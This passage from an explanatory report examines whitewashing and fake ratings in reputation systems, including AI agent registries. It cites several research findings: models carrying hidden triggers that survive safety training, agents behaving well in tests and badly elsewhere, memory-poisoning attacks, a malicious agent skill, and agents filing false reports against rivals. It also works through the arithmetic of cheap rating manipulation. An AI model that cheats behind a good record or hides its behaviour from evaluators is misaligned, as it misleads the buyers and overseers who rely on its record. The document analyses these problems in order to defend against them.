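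### Treating strangers as recent strangers behaved

A fixed penalty falls on honest newcomers even when there are no whitewashers. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, therefore tested a policy that adapts to how recent strangers have behaved. Users help the next stranger with a probability equal to the number of services strangers have provided divided by the number they have received.

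For example, if strangers have recently given as much as they took, a user helps every stranger. With the simulation's settings, the probability of helping the next stranger falls to 83% after one stranger takes a file and to 45% after five in a row do. It rises again when strangers provide files.

The simulated networks normally had 100 users and ran for 1,000 rounds. In each round, every user requested one file and received one request on average. The receiver of a file gained 7 points and the sender lost 1, so the average score could reach 6 points per round. At the start, a third of the users always helped, a third never did, and a third reciprocated, helping each person according to how much that person had given and taken. Users gradually switched to strategies they saw earning more. In the whitewashing tests, those who never helped changed their names after every transaction.

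The results depended on how the reciprocating users treated strangers and on whether they could see a shared record of everyone's conduct or only remembered their own dealings:

| Policy toward strangers | Shared record | Own memory only |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |
| Always refuse | Cooperation succeeds | Cooperation fails |
| Adapt to recent strangers | As good as always refusing, until turnover reaches about 10% per round | Much better than always refusing |

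When reciprocating users always helped strangers, whitewashers did best, so other users copied them. Always refusing strangers stopped the whitewashers, but if honest users relied on their own memory, two of them would refuse each other at their first meeting, and each would then have a reason to refuse the next time. A shared record solved this only because some users had started out helping everyone and built up a good record. In simulations without such users, always refusing strangers failed even with a shared record.

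Even without whitewashing, memory alone did little to sustain cooperation in larger networks. In two example runs, a network of 60 users settled at 3.7 points per round, while one of 120 reached only 0.5. Users in the larger network met the same partner less often, and they could not see what a partner had done for others.

The adaptive policy does not overturn Friedman and Resnick's result. If strangers have been behaving well, users help them, so a whitewasher can take a file without giving anything back. This makes users slightly less willing to help later strangers, but most of that harm falls on people other than the whitewasher. Simulated users who slowly copy successful neighbors may not exploit this opening for a while, whereas the players in the theorem would exploit it at once. An AI agent that actively searches for profitable openings may behave more like those players. In practice,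 the adaptive policy has the advantage of putting little burden on honest newcomers when whitewashers are rare.

### Can cooperation survive evolution?

*The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) studies what happens when successful strategies spread through a population and unsuccessful ones die out. It begins with tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player cooperates at the first meeting and afterwards copies the partner's last move. When names are permanent and the chance of meeting again is high enough, a population of tit-for-tat players can resist any other strategy.

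When names are free, a whitewasher can cheat and then avoid retaliation by taking a new name. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two cheats get 1 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Because tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers, a whitewasher gets 5 points every time it meets one of them, while tit-for-tat players get only 3 from each other, so whitewashing spreads.

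Cooperating with strangers only some of the time does not help. If tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers half the time, whitewashers average 3 points against them, while the tit-for-tat players average 2.25 among themselves. Whitewashers keep an advantage as long as there is any chance that tit-for-tat players will cooperate with a stranger, and if there is no chance, nobody starts to cooperate. A charge for each new name can protect tit-for-tat if it is somewhat larger than the 2 extra points a cheat gains.

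A small group of cooperators can still spread among whitewashers if they deal with each other often enough. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat players who always trust strangers do better than the surrounding whitewashers if more than a third of their dealings are with each other. This requires some control over whom they meet, which random matching does not give them.

Public scores change the result. In a second model, one player in each pair can give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Players get a good score if they helped the last time they had the chance and a bad one otherwise. "Discriminators" help partners with good scores, refuse those with bad scores and help strangers with a fixed probability. Whitewashers never help and always appear as strangers.

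Feldman and Chuang found that discriminators can drive out whitewashers, but only if they help strangers less than half the time. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, as in the file swap described earlier, their formula lowers the limit to about a quarter when almost everyone is a discriminator and scores are nearly always known. The limit of one half also depends on their assumption that half the players start with good scores. Discriminators can win while helping strangers more often if everyone starts with a good score, but whitewashers always win if everyone starts with a bad one.

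More rounds of play also favor whitewashers. An ordinary cheat builds up a bad score and gets less help over time, but a whitewasher still looks like a newcomer in the hundredth round.

In this model, distrust of strangers lowers the average payoff even after the last whitewasher has gone. The payoff is proportional to the probability of helping strangers, so a population that helps them a quarter of the time earns a quarter of what it would if it always helped. Never helping strangers always defeats the whitewashers under the original assumptions, but it eventually reduces the average payoff to zero.

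This is far worse than the 5% loss in the earlier example, and the scoring rule explains much of the difference. A discriminator who refuses a stranger gets a bad score, so others refuse the discriminator and damage their own scores. In Friedman and Resnick's model, by contrast, a veteran who demands dues stays in good standing. A rating system that treats justified caution the same as cheating therefore greatly increases the losses from distrusting newcomers.

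### Markets that welcome newcomers

Real markets often seem to treat newcomers better than these models predict. The postcard dealer in the eBay experiment, for instance, sold only slightly fewer lots under new names than under his established one. Ordinary traders might seem to have already solved the problem the theorem describes.

However, newcomers can pay dues without being visibly mistreated. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an eBay seller who ships to established buyers at once but waits for a new buyer's check to clear. New sellers may have to accept lower prices. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first and risk getting nothing back. The economist Carl Shapiro had suggested in 1983 that new firms might similarly sell below cost to build a reputation. The newcomer takes a loss on what customers see as an introductory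 offer.

Studies of eBay prices give only mixed evidence that new sellers receive lower prices. Newcomers there may have been disadvantaged in other ways, or hardly at all.

A market can also welcome newcomers if something else deters people from returning under new names. In Wibral's market with permanent profiles, where existing sellers could not come back as new ones, buyers trusted new sellers slightly more than the average seller. eBay links accounts, which may have a similar effect, at least on suspended sellers. Many people are also honest without any incentive, whereas the theorem assumes self-interested players.

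Other communities welcome newcomers until someone takes advantage of them. Friedman and Resnick retell a 1998 *New York Times* report about an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 had deceived the group for months. When members found out, many stopped posting, and the group agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents. The suspicion put off some newcomers. The same report described a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When one group expelled her, she joined another and told new stories.

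## What an AI agent's name is attached to, and what agent registries show

An AI agent can keep its name while everything behind the name changes, whereas the woman who moved from one support group to the next remained the same person. An agent's ratings are useful to a buyer only if the agent now using the name resembles the one that earned them.

### What can change behind a name

Hu and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a combination of the model, its operator's standing instructions, the tools it may use, the memory it keeps outside the model, and the software that connects them. The operator can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. Suppose the freight-rate seller earns 200 good ratings with a capable model and a paid subscription to a shipping database. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model and cancels the subscription. Buyers still see the 200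 good ratings, even though the agent earned them with the old model and the database. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering.

An agent can also change without any decision by its operator. Model providers regularly update their models, sometimes without notice. Outsiders can tamper with an agent's memory. In one attack that Hu and colleagues cite, ordinary queries planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate. A single name may also refer to a team of agents, in which a coordinator passes each job to one of several others running different models. If names can be traded, the owner can change too.

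Copying an agent costs almost nothing. Its operator can start another instance, as in clean-slate laundering, and an outsider can sometimes imitate it by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Hu and colleagues warn that buyers may trust such a copy because it behaves like a respected original. But the copy does not inherit the original's ratings, so buyers who check ratings will see it as a newcomer.

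### Eight conditions for a working reputation

Hu and colleagues build their case against reputation on eight conditions, which they collect from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. They consider all eight necessary and argue that language-model agents meet none of them:

| Condition | What it requires | Why agents fail it, on this argument |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party still exists when later buyers read the ratings | The name stays while the parts behind it change |
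| Behavioral continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | New instructions can change an agent's character, which also drifts in ordinary use |
| Iteration | The same parties keep dealing | A different configuration may turn up each time |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember | The operator can wipe or edit the agent's memory |
| Observability | Others can see or hear about the conduct | An agent may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere |
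| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts the rated party | The agent feels no loss, and its model does not learn from one |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | A fresh instance takes seconds |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and behave better | Each agent runs separately and learns nothing from another's punishment |

They sort the consequences into four failures, beginning with identifiability. A registered name, web address or payment account identifies a container, and buyers cannot check what is inside it.

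An agent's past behavior does not reliably predict its future behavior, because the model behind its name does not behave consistently. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. In another, researchers trained models to behave well until they met a hidden trigger, and later safety training did not remove the bad behavior. An agent like that could complete every early sale honestly and still cheat in a later, more important one.

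A high score then loses credibility because it no longer provides much information about the agent. Buyers may give the agent larger jobs than they should, and regulators may examine the score when they should examine the operator.

Hu and colleagues call the remaining failure rehabilitability, and it concerns punishment. They imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator tells an agent that it is serving a sentence for past misconduct. The agent may write a convincing apology and promise to reform, but it forgets the lesson when its context resets.

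The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct identity states. Courts have never settled which of them should answer for a crime or a contract. Hu and colleagues think the problem is harder for agents, because a patient's identities share a body. In their view, all eight conditions hold for people only because people have bodies that last, can suffer and are hard to copy.

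### Does it matter that the agent feels nothing?

Ratings may still give the operator a reason to maintain quality. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a player is whoever chooses how to act and receives the payoff, which for an AI agent is the operator. If the freight-rate seller's operator cancels the database subscription, the next buyers get worse files and leave worse ratings. Orders then fall, and the lost income gives the operator a reason to restore the subscription. Restaurant reviews work similarly when the owner hires a new cook. They may mislead diners for a few weeks, but they encourage the owner to choose the cook carefully.

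Hu and colleagues partly accept this. They answer the objection that corporations have reputations without bodies by saying that a company's reputation rests on the people behind it, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who may face prosecution. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose operator loses money when its ratings fall. But Hu and colleagues expect operators to become harder to hold accountable as agents delegate to other agents. The person at the end of a long chain may then take the blame for decisions they did not understand or control.

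Long subcontracting chains weaken blame more than they weaken ratings. It may be unfair to prosecute the furniture importer for what a subcontracted agent did, but if the importer loses customers over it, it will choose subcontractors more carefully. Even an agent without an operator may need income to pay for its computing, so bad ratings could drive it out of the market.

Hu and colleagues also answer several objections about stability. Better training may make models steadier, but the operator can still replace a well-behaved model with another. Future models may learn from experience, but a model that keeps learning also keeps changing. People change too, but nobody can run a thousand copies of a person or reset a person to an earlier state. These replies give buyers good reason to doubt old ratings, but they don't show that an operator with customers to lose will ignore new ratings.

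The operator's incentive does depend on costly identity, one of the eight conditions. Even here, Hu and colleagues overstate the theory. They cite Friedman and Resnick as proving that cooperation collapses when names are free, and they say that punishing newcomers destroys the market. In the earlier worked example, however, newcomer dues kept cooperation going with a loss of about 5%.

### Keeping ratings up to date

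Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically tying an agent's name to its configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. This would stop an operator from selling a cheap model's work on an expensive model's record. But a seller with a bad record could whitewash it by changing a line of its instructions and starting clean under the same name, unless the new evaluation caught the problem. An honest seller might be treated as a newcomer again after every upgrade. Hu and colleagues leave open how fine-grained the binding should be.

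Another approach is to let old ratings fade. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a shared service through which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. By default, a rating loses half its weight every three days. The researchers simulated agents that answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly, and Cairn detected 95% of them within the simulated period. A record can therefore reflect changes in an agent's behavior if new ratings arrive often enough.

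Fading has the same drawback as a reset. After 30 days, a rating keeps about a thousandth of its weight, so a cheat that can wait a month does not need a new name. Something like this happened in the simulations. Agents with bad scores got little business, their ratings faded, other agents began using them again, and Cairn had to detect them a second time.

Chard and colleagues found that Cairn's scores stayed reliable only while most raters were honest. When the share of dishonest raters approached half, the scores marked nearly all honest agents as bad.

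### The ERC-8004 registries

The largest public test of agent reputation so far uses ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can quietly edit it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organizations could find and assess each other without existing trust. The standard went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two compatible blockchains with lower fees.

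The identity registry, one of the standard's three registries, gives each agent a number and a digital token. The token points to a file, usually stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and its services. If the owner transfers the token, the agent keeps its number and the ratings attached to it. A buyer may therefore be reading ratings that a previous owner earned.

The reputation registry stores ratings, each with a number and two optional labels for what it measures, such as reliability or response time. The reviewer can add a link to further details, including proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke a rating, but it stays visible and is marked as revoked. The rated agent cannot remove it.

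The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might put up a stake and repeat the job, or supply a cryptographic proof that the right program ran. De Rossi and colleagues intended security to increase with the risk of the task, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working validation registry on the three main networks by mid-May 2026, so buyers had only the ratings to rely on.

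The deployed version also dropped an important safeguard from the August 2025 draft, which required an agent that accepted a job to authorize its client to leave feedback. Now any wallet (an account controlled by a secret key) can rate any agent, except for wallets registered as the agent's owner or as authorized to act for it. Anyone can generate as many wallets as they like, so an owner can rate their own agent by using another wallet.

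### Who wrote the ratings

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers every registration and rating on the three networks from launch to May 13, 2026. By then, owners had registered 173,473 agents, and reviewers had left about 155,000 ratings.

Most of the names did not belong to working agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. Nearly half of Ethereum's names were registered in batches, with up to 182 in a single transaction. On BSC, tens of thousands of agents had the same one-sentence description. Bulk registration is not always suspicious, since some platforms register names for their users. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 names and transferred nearly all of them to different wallets.

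To look for Sybil attacks, the researchers traced where each reviewer's money came from. A new wallet needs a little currency to pay transaction fees, and someone has to send it. If one wallet sent another its first funds, and that wallet did the same for a third, the researchers placed all three in the same family. They flagged reviewers that belonged to the same family, even on different networks. They left out funding from smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

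The results were as follows:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those ratings are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

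A shared source of money does not prove that one person controls the wallets. Customers who withdraw from the same exchange could also look related, so the method may flag some independent reviewers. But many of the reviewers behaved in ways that make an innocent explanation less likely. On BSC, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that network. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings.

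A separate check of reviewers funded through smart contracts found an even more regular pattern on Base, where one operator had funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

Fake ratings did not always help the agents that received them. For agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, the researchers compared scores with and without the flagged reviewers' ratings. Those ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC, perhaps because so many of the flagged BSC ratings were 70s.

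### Why a score costs less than a cent to move

The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can move the average to any target *t*. The rating needed is

(*n* + 1)*t* - *nm*.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about -155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

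Capping ratings at 100 would stop that attack but would not make manipulation expensive. The researchers used an average rating of 90 as the threshold for trust, and the typical agent in the study needed only one top rating to reach it. For example, one more rating of 100 raises an agent with four ratings averaging 88 to 90.4. The median cost is therefore the fee for a single rating, about a quarter of a cent on Base.

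On Base, the typical agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of the attack. Most of these agents were therefore doing little business.

Reviewers rarely offered evidence that they had bought anything. At least 98.7% of ratings on each network came with neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Ratings with a claimed proof of payment were no more reliable, since the registry does not check the claim. On Base, 92.6% of these ratings came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence.

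These figures describe the raw ratings, and the standard includes a warning against averaging them without choosing whose ratings to count. Other services are meant to filter reviewers and calculate better scores, and at least one, Helixa, already calculates its own scores for agents on Base. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that the wider system for judging reviewers did not yet exist. Even with such a system, filtering could not make up for missing honest ratings.

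### Has anyone caught a whitewasher?

The ERC-8004 study measures fake ratings and cheap names, not whitewashing. A list of 173,473 names could include many returning cheats or none.

An operator with a low score may not need a new name. On Base, it can add a rating of 100 from another wallet for a fraction of a cent and keep whatever real ratings it has. Each network also keeps its own ratings, so an agent with a low score on Base could register on BSC and look new to a buyer who checked only there. The researchers found no correlation between the BSC and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both networks.

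The closest documented case of an attacker returning under a new name comes from ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills", which are packages that give agents such as OpenClaw new abilities. According to *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026), by the security company Snyk, one of its researchers identified a malicious skill called "clawhub" on February 2, 2026, after 7,743 downloads. The skill made the user's computer fetch and run a script from the attacker's server. It was taken down the next day, and later that day another Snyk researcher found that the attacker had returned with a renamed version, "clawdhub1".

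Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed the marketplace from February to May 2026. More than three months after the first public reports, new malicious skills were still using a server at the internet address given in Snyk's report. This linked them to the earlier skills even though the names had changed.

Both reports show attackers continuing after a skill was removed. OpenClaw's rules also allow it to ban accounts for severe abuse, but neither report establishes that a banned publisher returned under a new account. There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case of an agent or a publisher doing this. As on eBay, a successful return would be hard to spot, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that returns are rare.

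### Do agents use the records they have?

A bad record deters cheating only if buyers act on it. The agents in the puzzle experiment used what they remembered of a partner, but two other experiments from 2026 found that agents can have a truthful record of a partner and make little use of it.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small language models by rewarding correct final answers. They gave the models math and programming questions, answers from two partners, and a record of five earlier rounds in which one partner had always been right and the other always wrong. They then switched the partners' roles in the current round, so that the partner with the perfect record gave the wrong answer.

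A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the switch. But when partners explained their reasoning, the change in accuracy ranged only from a 5.4-point fall to a 2.7-point rise. The models were judging the answers themselves and largely ignoring who gave them. This worked here because the partner with the bad record was now right. It would work less well against a seller who can make invented freight rates look convincing.

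These models had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Zhou and colleagues also improved results by having models study the partners' history and write an assessment before seeing the new question. Leading models then picked the reliable partner more than 85% of the time. When the researchers switched the roles again, the accuracy of one of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, fell by over 40%. It had begun to rely on the record, so a partner with a good record could mislead it.

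An agent that knows whom to distrust may still not act on that knowledge. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over a series of 20 projects. Any deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents gave one another trust scores and carried only those scores into the next game. Every game had at least one deal acceptable to all four honest agents.

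By the fifth game in the main version of the experiment, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of their assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. This may be partly because, judging by their written reasoning, some honest agents expected the saboteur to vote no, assumed the deal would fail, and voted against it too, even though the four honest agents had enough votes to pass it.

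The agents did better with explicit instructions on how to use the scores when making offers and voting. In groups with one hard bargainer and three more flexible agents, the model Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of games without trust scores. With scores alone, it reached a deal in 35.5% to 45% of games, depending on how the agents calculated the scores. With both scores and instructions, it reached a deal in 58% to 68.5% of games.

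Sarker and colleagues then checked whether the instructions had simply led to better scores. They took the scores that agents had formed without the instructions and gave them to agents that had the instructions. These agents reached deals in 61.5% to 66% of games, so the original scores had been good enough. Instructions with random scores did not produce a significant improvement. The benefit varied by model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at most 16 points, with no significant gain in groups with two hard bargainers.

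In both experiments, partners kept their names and nobody could fake the record, so neither shows how agents would handle ratings like those on ERC-8004. They suggest that an operator can make a buying agent use a record by telling it when to read it and what to do with it. Agents that follow such instructions might avoid badly rated sellers more consistently than the eBay buyers who never opened a seller's profile. Sellers with bad ratings would then have a stronger reason to change their names.

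## When an agent gains by destroying its own good record

A seller with an excellent record can also gain by cheating and then changing its name, because customers trust it with more money. Human sellers have long built up a record on small sales to cheat on a large one, and *ReputationPro* (2013) mentions a Californian who cheated buyers in transactions worth over $300,000. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) explains that this works best where every rating counts equally, whatever the size of the sale. Gatta and colleagues built a model to work out when this kind of cheating is profitable.

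### What a record brings in

In the model, a record has a level and a depth. The level is the average rating, and the depth is how much recent evidence supports it. Both run from 0 to 1. An agent with two perfect ratings has a high level but little depth.

Level and depth both attract business (v in the model), and each matters more when the other is high. In the numerical tests, v is the square root of their product, so an agent with a perfect level of 1 but a depth of 0.04 gets a fifth of the maximum business.

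In each period, the operator chooses between honest service and cheating. Honest service earns a fee f for every dollar of business. The operator also decides how much effort to put into quality, which costs money now and pays off only later, through better ratings. An operator who cheats keeps a share θ (theta) of the money customers have entrusted to the agent, then pays a cost K to return to business and starts again with a poor record. K covers only the direct costs of re-entry because the model counts the lost business separately.

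A freight-booking agent might take money from importers, pass it on to carriers, and keep 10% as commission. Its operator could instead keep 60% and disappear, with the rest already paid to carriers. If a better record doubles the agent's business, it doubles both the commission the operator would lose by cheating and the amount the operator could steal.

### When cheating pays at once

The simplest comparison looks at a single period. Suppose the agent must deposit a stake of s for every dollar of business, and loses it by cheating. An honest agent gets its stake back but cannot use the money in the meantime, which costs it a for every dollar tied up. Leaving out the cost of effort, the two choices bring in:

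- honest service: (f - *as*)v
- cheating: (θ - s)v - K

Cheating therefore brings in more at once if

[θ - f - s(1 - a)]v > K.

For the freight agent, θ is 0.6 and f is 0.1. Suppose K is $2,000. Without a stake, the condition is 0.5v > $2,000, so cheating pays at once when the agent handles more than $4,000 per period. At $10,000, the operator could earn $1,000 in commission, or steal $6,000 and spend $2,000 on re-entry.

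With a = 0.1, a stake of 30 cents per dollar changes the condition to 0.23v > 2 and raises the threshold to about $8,700. If the best possible record brought in $20,000 of business, a stake of about 44 cents per dollar would remove the immediate gain at every level of business. Honest effort also costs money, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower and the stake needed is somewhat higher.

### Counting future income

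An operator that cheats today also gives up tomorrow's commission. In the model, a dollar earned in the next period is worth β (beta) dollars today. β is close to 1 for a patient operator, and also for a busy one, because its next customer arrives sooner. A dollar in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 - β) dollars, which is $5 when β is 0.8 and $10 when it is 0.9.

The operator now compares two totals:

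- honest service: this period's profit after effort, plus β times the value of the record it will have next period
- cheating: this period's gain after the stake and K, plus β times the value of a fresh start

The value of a record depends on everything the operator might do later, including cheating again. Gatta and colleagues proved that this problem has exactly one solution and that a better record is never worth less to its owner. They found an explicit formula for the limiting case in which records hardly change from one period to the next. An honest agent then keeps its present business indefinitely, while one that restarts stays at a newcomer's level of business, v₀. If the operator would work honestly after restarting, cheating pays when

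[(θ - s)(1 - β) - (f - *as*)]v > (1 - β)K - β(f - *as*)v₀.

Suppose a new name brings the freight agent $1,000 of business per period and there is no stake. The formula gives these results:

| Value today of $1 next period (β) | Lasting value of honest work, per dollar of business | Cheating pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.20 | $4,750 |
| 0.7 | $0.33 | $6,625 |
| 0.8 | $0.50 | $16,000 |
| 0.9 | $1.00 | Never |

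The pattern follows from the middle column. Cheating yields a one-time 60 cents per dollar of business. When β is 0.8, honest commission on that dollar is worth 50 cents in the long run, so each extra dollar of business adds 10 cents to the net gain from cheating, and the agents with the best records cheat. When β is 0.9, the commission is worth a dollar, so a better record makes the operator more reluctant to cheat. The effect reverses at a β of about 0.83.

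Agents with weak records can be the ones that cheat if re-entry is free. Suppose β is 0.9, K is zero, and customers still entrust $1,000 to any new name. An operator could steal $600 in every period, each time under a fresh name, instead of earning $100 in commission as an honest newcomer. By the formula for this case, even an established agent would switch to serial cheating if it handled less than $13,500. If customers trusted new names with only $100, that limit would fall to $1,350, which is how newcomer dues protect a market in the model.

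### How fast records change

The explicit formula exaggerates what a cheat loses if a new name can recover quickly. Under the model's assumptions, recovery is faster, and a cheat loses less by restarting, when each period's ratings replace a larger share of the old score. If the share is 10%, a new name that gives perfect service needs 7 periods to reach half the maximum level. If it is 0.1%, the new name needs 683. In the version that the researchers used for their calculations, depth builds more slowly, and reaching half the maximum takes 23 periods at the faster rate and more than 2,000 at the slower one.

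Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer to test the formula. They set θ at 0.7, f at 0.06 and β at 0.9, and let records change by 0.1% per period. The formula predicts that agents gain by cheating if they have more than about 45% of the maximum business. The full solution closely matched this prediction. With a stake of 30 cents per dollar, no agent gained by cheating.

As the rate of change rose to 1%, 10% and 20%, the full solution diverged from the formula. The temptation to cheat no longer always rose with the record, and this pattern stopped holding at lower rates for some agents than for others. More patience and larger stakes still generally narrowed the range of records at which an agent gained by cheating.

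### What a stake costs an honest agent

With a stake of 30 cents per dollar of business, the freight operator with a β of 0.8 would never cheat, because the stake reduces the gain from cheating to 30 cents per dollar, while honest work is still worth 35 cents.

However, a cheat loses a stake once, while an honest agent pays to tie up the money in every period. If a is 0.1 and β is 0.95, each dollar of stake costs a cheat $1 and an agent that stays honest a total of $2. A stake of 30 cents then shrinks the advantage of honesty from $1.40 to $1.10 per dollar of business, so the operator still prefers to be honest.

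In the limiting case, Gatta and colleagues found that a larger stake does not cause more agents to cheat as long as honest work remains profitable. They did not analyze cases where tying up the stake costs more than the fee. To reduce this cost, they suggest paying interest on the stake or accepting assets that have few other uses.

A stake can also lower the quality of honest work. In the freight example, it cuts the profit on each dollar of business from 10 cents to 7. The extra business that better ratings bring is then less profitable, so the operator has less reason to spend money on earning them, and might check carriers' prices less often. For agents that always stay honest, the researchers proved that a larger stake never increases effort and may reduce it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

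They also found that an agent may make less effort once its score is high, because it has less to gain from raising it further. A deeper record may instead lead an agent to make more effort, because customers respond more strongly to a good score backed by plenty of evidence.

### Keeping the damaged name

An agent can cheat under its existing name and still keep most of its business. Suppose it has a level of 0.9 and a depth of 0.8, which bring it 85% of the maximum business. It cheats for one period and receives the worst possible rating. If each period counts for 10% of the score, its level falls to 0.81, while its depth hardly changes. It still gets 81% of the maximum business, compared with about 1% if it started again under a new name.

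Gatta and colleagues proved that an agent with a well-developed record finds cheating at least as attractive when it can keep its damaged name as when it has to start over, provided each future record is worth the same in both cases. Their computer solutions, which let those values differ, generally gave the same result. An operator that keeps its name may also avoid the direct cost of re-entry.

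Whitewashing helps an operator only when its old name is worth less than a new one, so taking away a good name is a punishment even if a new one is free. If a marketplace lets a long record outweigh a serious fraud, the cheat has no reason to whitewash, but this is a poor result because the cheat keeps most of its customers.

The example gives a period of fraud the same weight as a period of honest service. A marketplace could count every victim or every stolen dollar instead, and the agent's score would fall much further.

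### Mixing good and bad conduct

If one betrayal barely lowers an operator's score, the operator can keep cheating occasionally and repair the score in between. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found a version of this problem in systems where agents report each other for breaking rules. In its simulations, agents marketed products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery, and could have rivals removed by reporting them. Some agents, including models trained only on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to reporting, filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

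One remedy was to give every reporter a score for reliability and to pay less attention to unreliable reporters. The score is

(2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + false reports).

A new reporter starts with a score of two-thirds. An agent that files one true report for every two false ones can continue indefinitely, because its score sinks toward one-third but never falls below it. At that level, it takes two of the agent's reports to trigger a check, compared with one from a newcomer.

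Making a false report count three times as much as a true one only lowers the level at which the score settles. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made the penalty grow, so that the second false report costs twice as much as the first, the third costs three times as much, and so on. For a reporter that is truthful half the time, the scores would be:

| Penalty for a false report | After 10 true and 10 false | After 100 true and 100 false |
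|---|---|---|
| Same weight as a true report | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Three times the weight | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Three times the weight, growing each time | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The growing penalty separated good agents from bad ones better than the simple score did in 10 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. In several tests with agents instructed to abuse the system, removing anyone who filed a false report worked better than the growing penalty, but it also removed honest agents that made a mistake.

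These scores rate reporters, but the arithmetic would be the same for a seller that delivers real files to some buyers and fake ones to others. A growing penalty would stop the seller from relying on its old successes. It would also give the seller a strong reason to change its name, because a score of 0.07 is far worse than the two-thirds that a newcomer gets. The simulated agents could not start again under a new name, since an agent earned nothing more after its removal.

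### One easy job and a new name

An agent that cheats and starts again under a new name loses less the sooner customers trust that name with valuable work. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) shows that one job can be enough to earn that trust if the marketplace uses success at one kind of task to predict success at another.

Results on related skills can help predict how well an agent will do a task it has rarely tried. For example, an agent that handles payments well may also be good at splitting bills. In simulations where agents had very different abilities and only one result for each skill, using evidence from related skills led to a 40% smaller loss of quality from choosing the wrong agent.

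Suppose a marketplace chooses agents for phone tasks by their success rate, counting each phone task fully and each note-taking task as a tenth of a phone task. An established agent has succeeded at 18 of 24 phone tasks and at all 24 note-taking tasks. Its score is

(18 + 2.4) / (24 + 2.4) = 77%.

A new name with one successful note-taking task and no phone tasks scores

0.1 / 0.1 = 100%.

The agent wins the phone task under its new name. The low weight makes no difference because it cancels out when the agent has no phone results. For the same reason, limiting the number of easy tasks an agent can do would not help.

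Xia and Wang tested this attack on the published results of 14 AI agents in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. They added an attacker that had perfect results in note-taking but could not do phone tasks. The attacker got the phone tasks, and lost quality rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. A whitewasher with a new name did the same damage. None of the ratings were fake, because a program had checked every task.

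Borrowing only between skills that are really related did not help either, because agents that were good at note-taking were usually also good at phone tasks. The only effective defense was to ignore related skills until an agent had tried at least one phone task, which reduced the lost quality to 0.

An attacker can get around this rule by trying a phone task and failing, but it then needs many easy successes to outweigh the failure on its record. In the test, an attacker with one failure needed 64 successful note-taking tasks, which brought its score to 86%. After two or more failures, 64 easy tasks were not enough. The defense makes the attack take much more effort, but it also denies honest agents credit for related work when they try something new.

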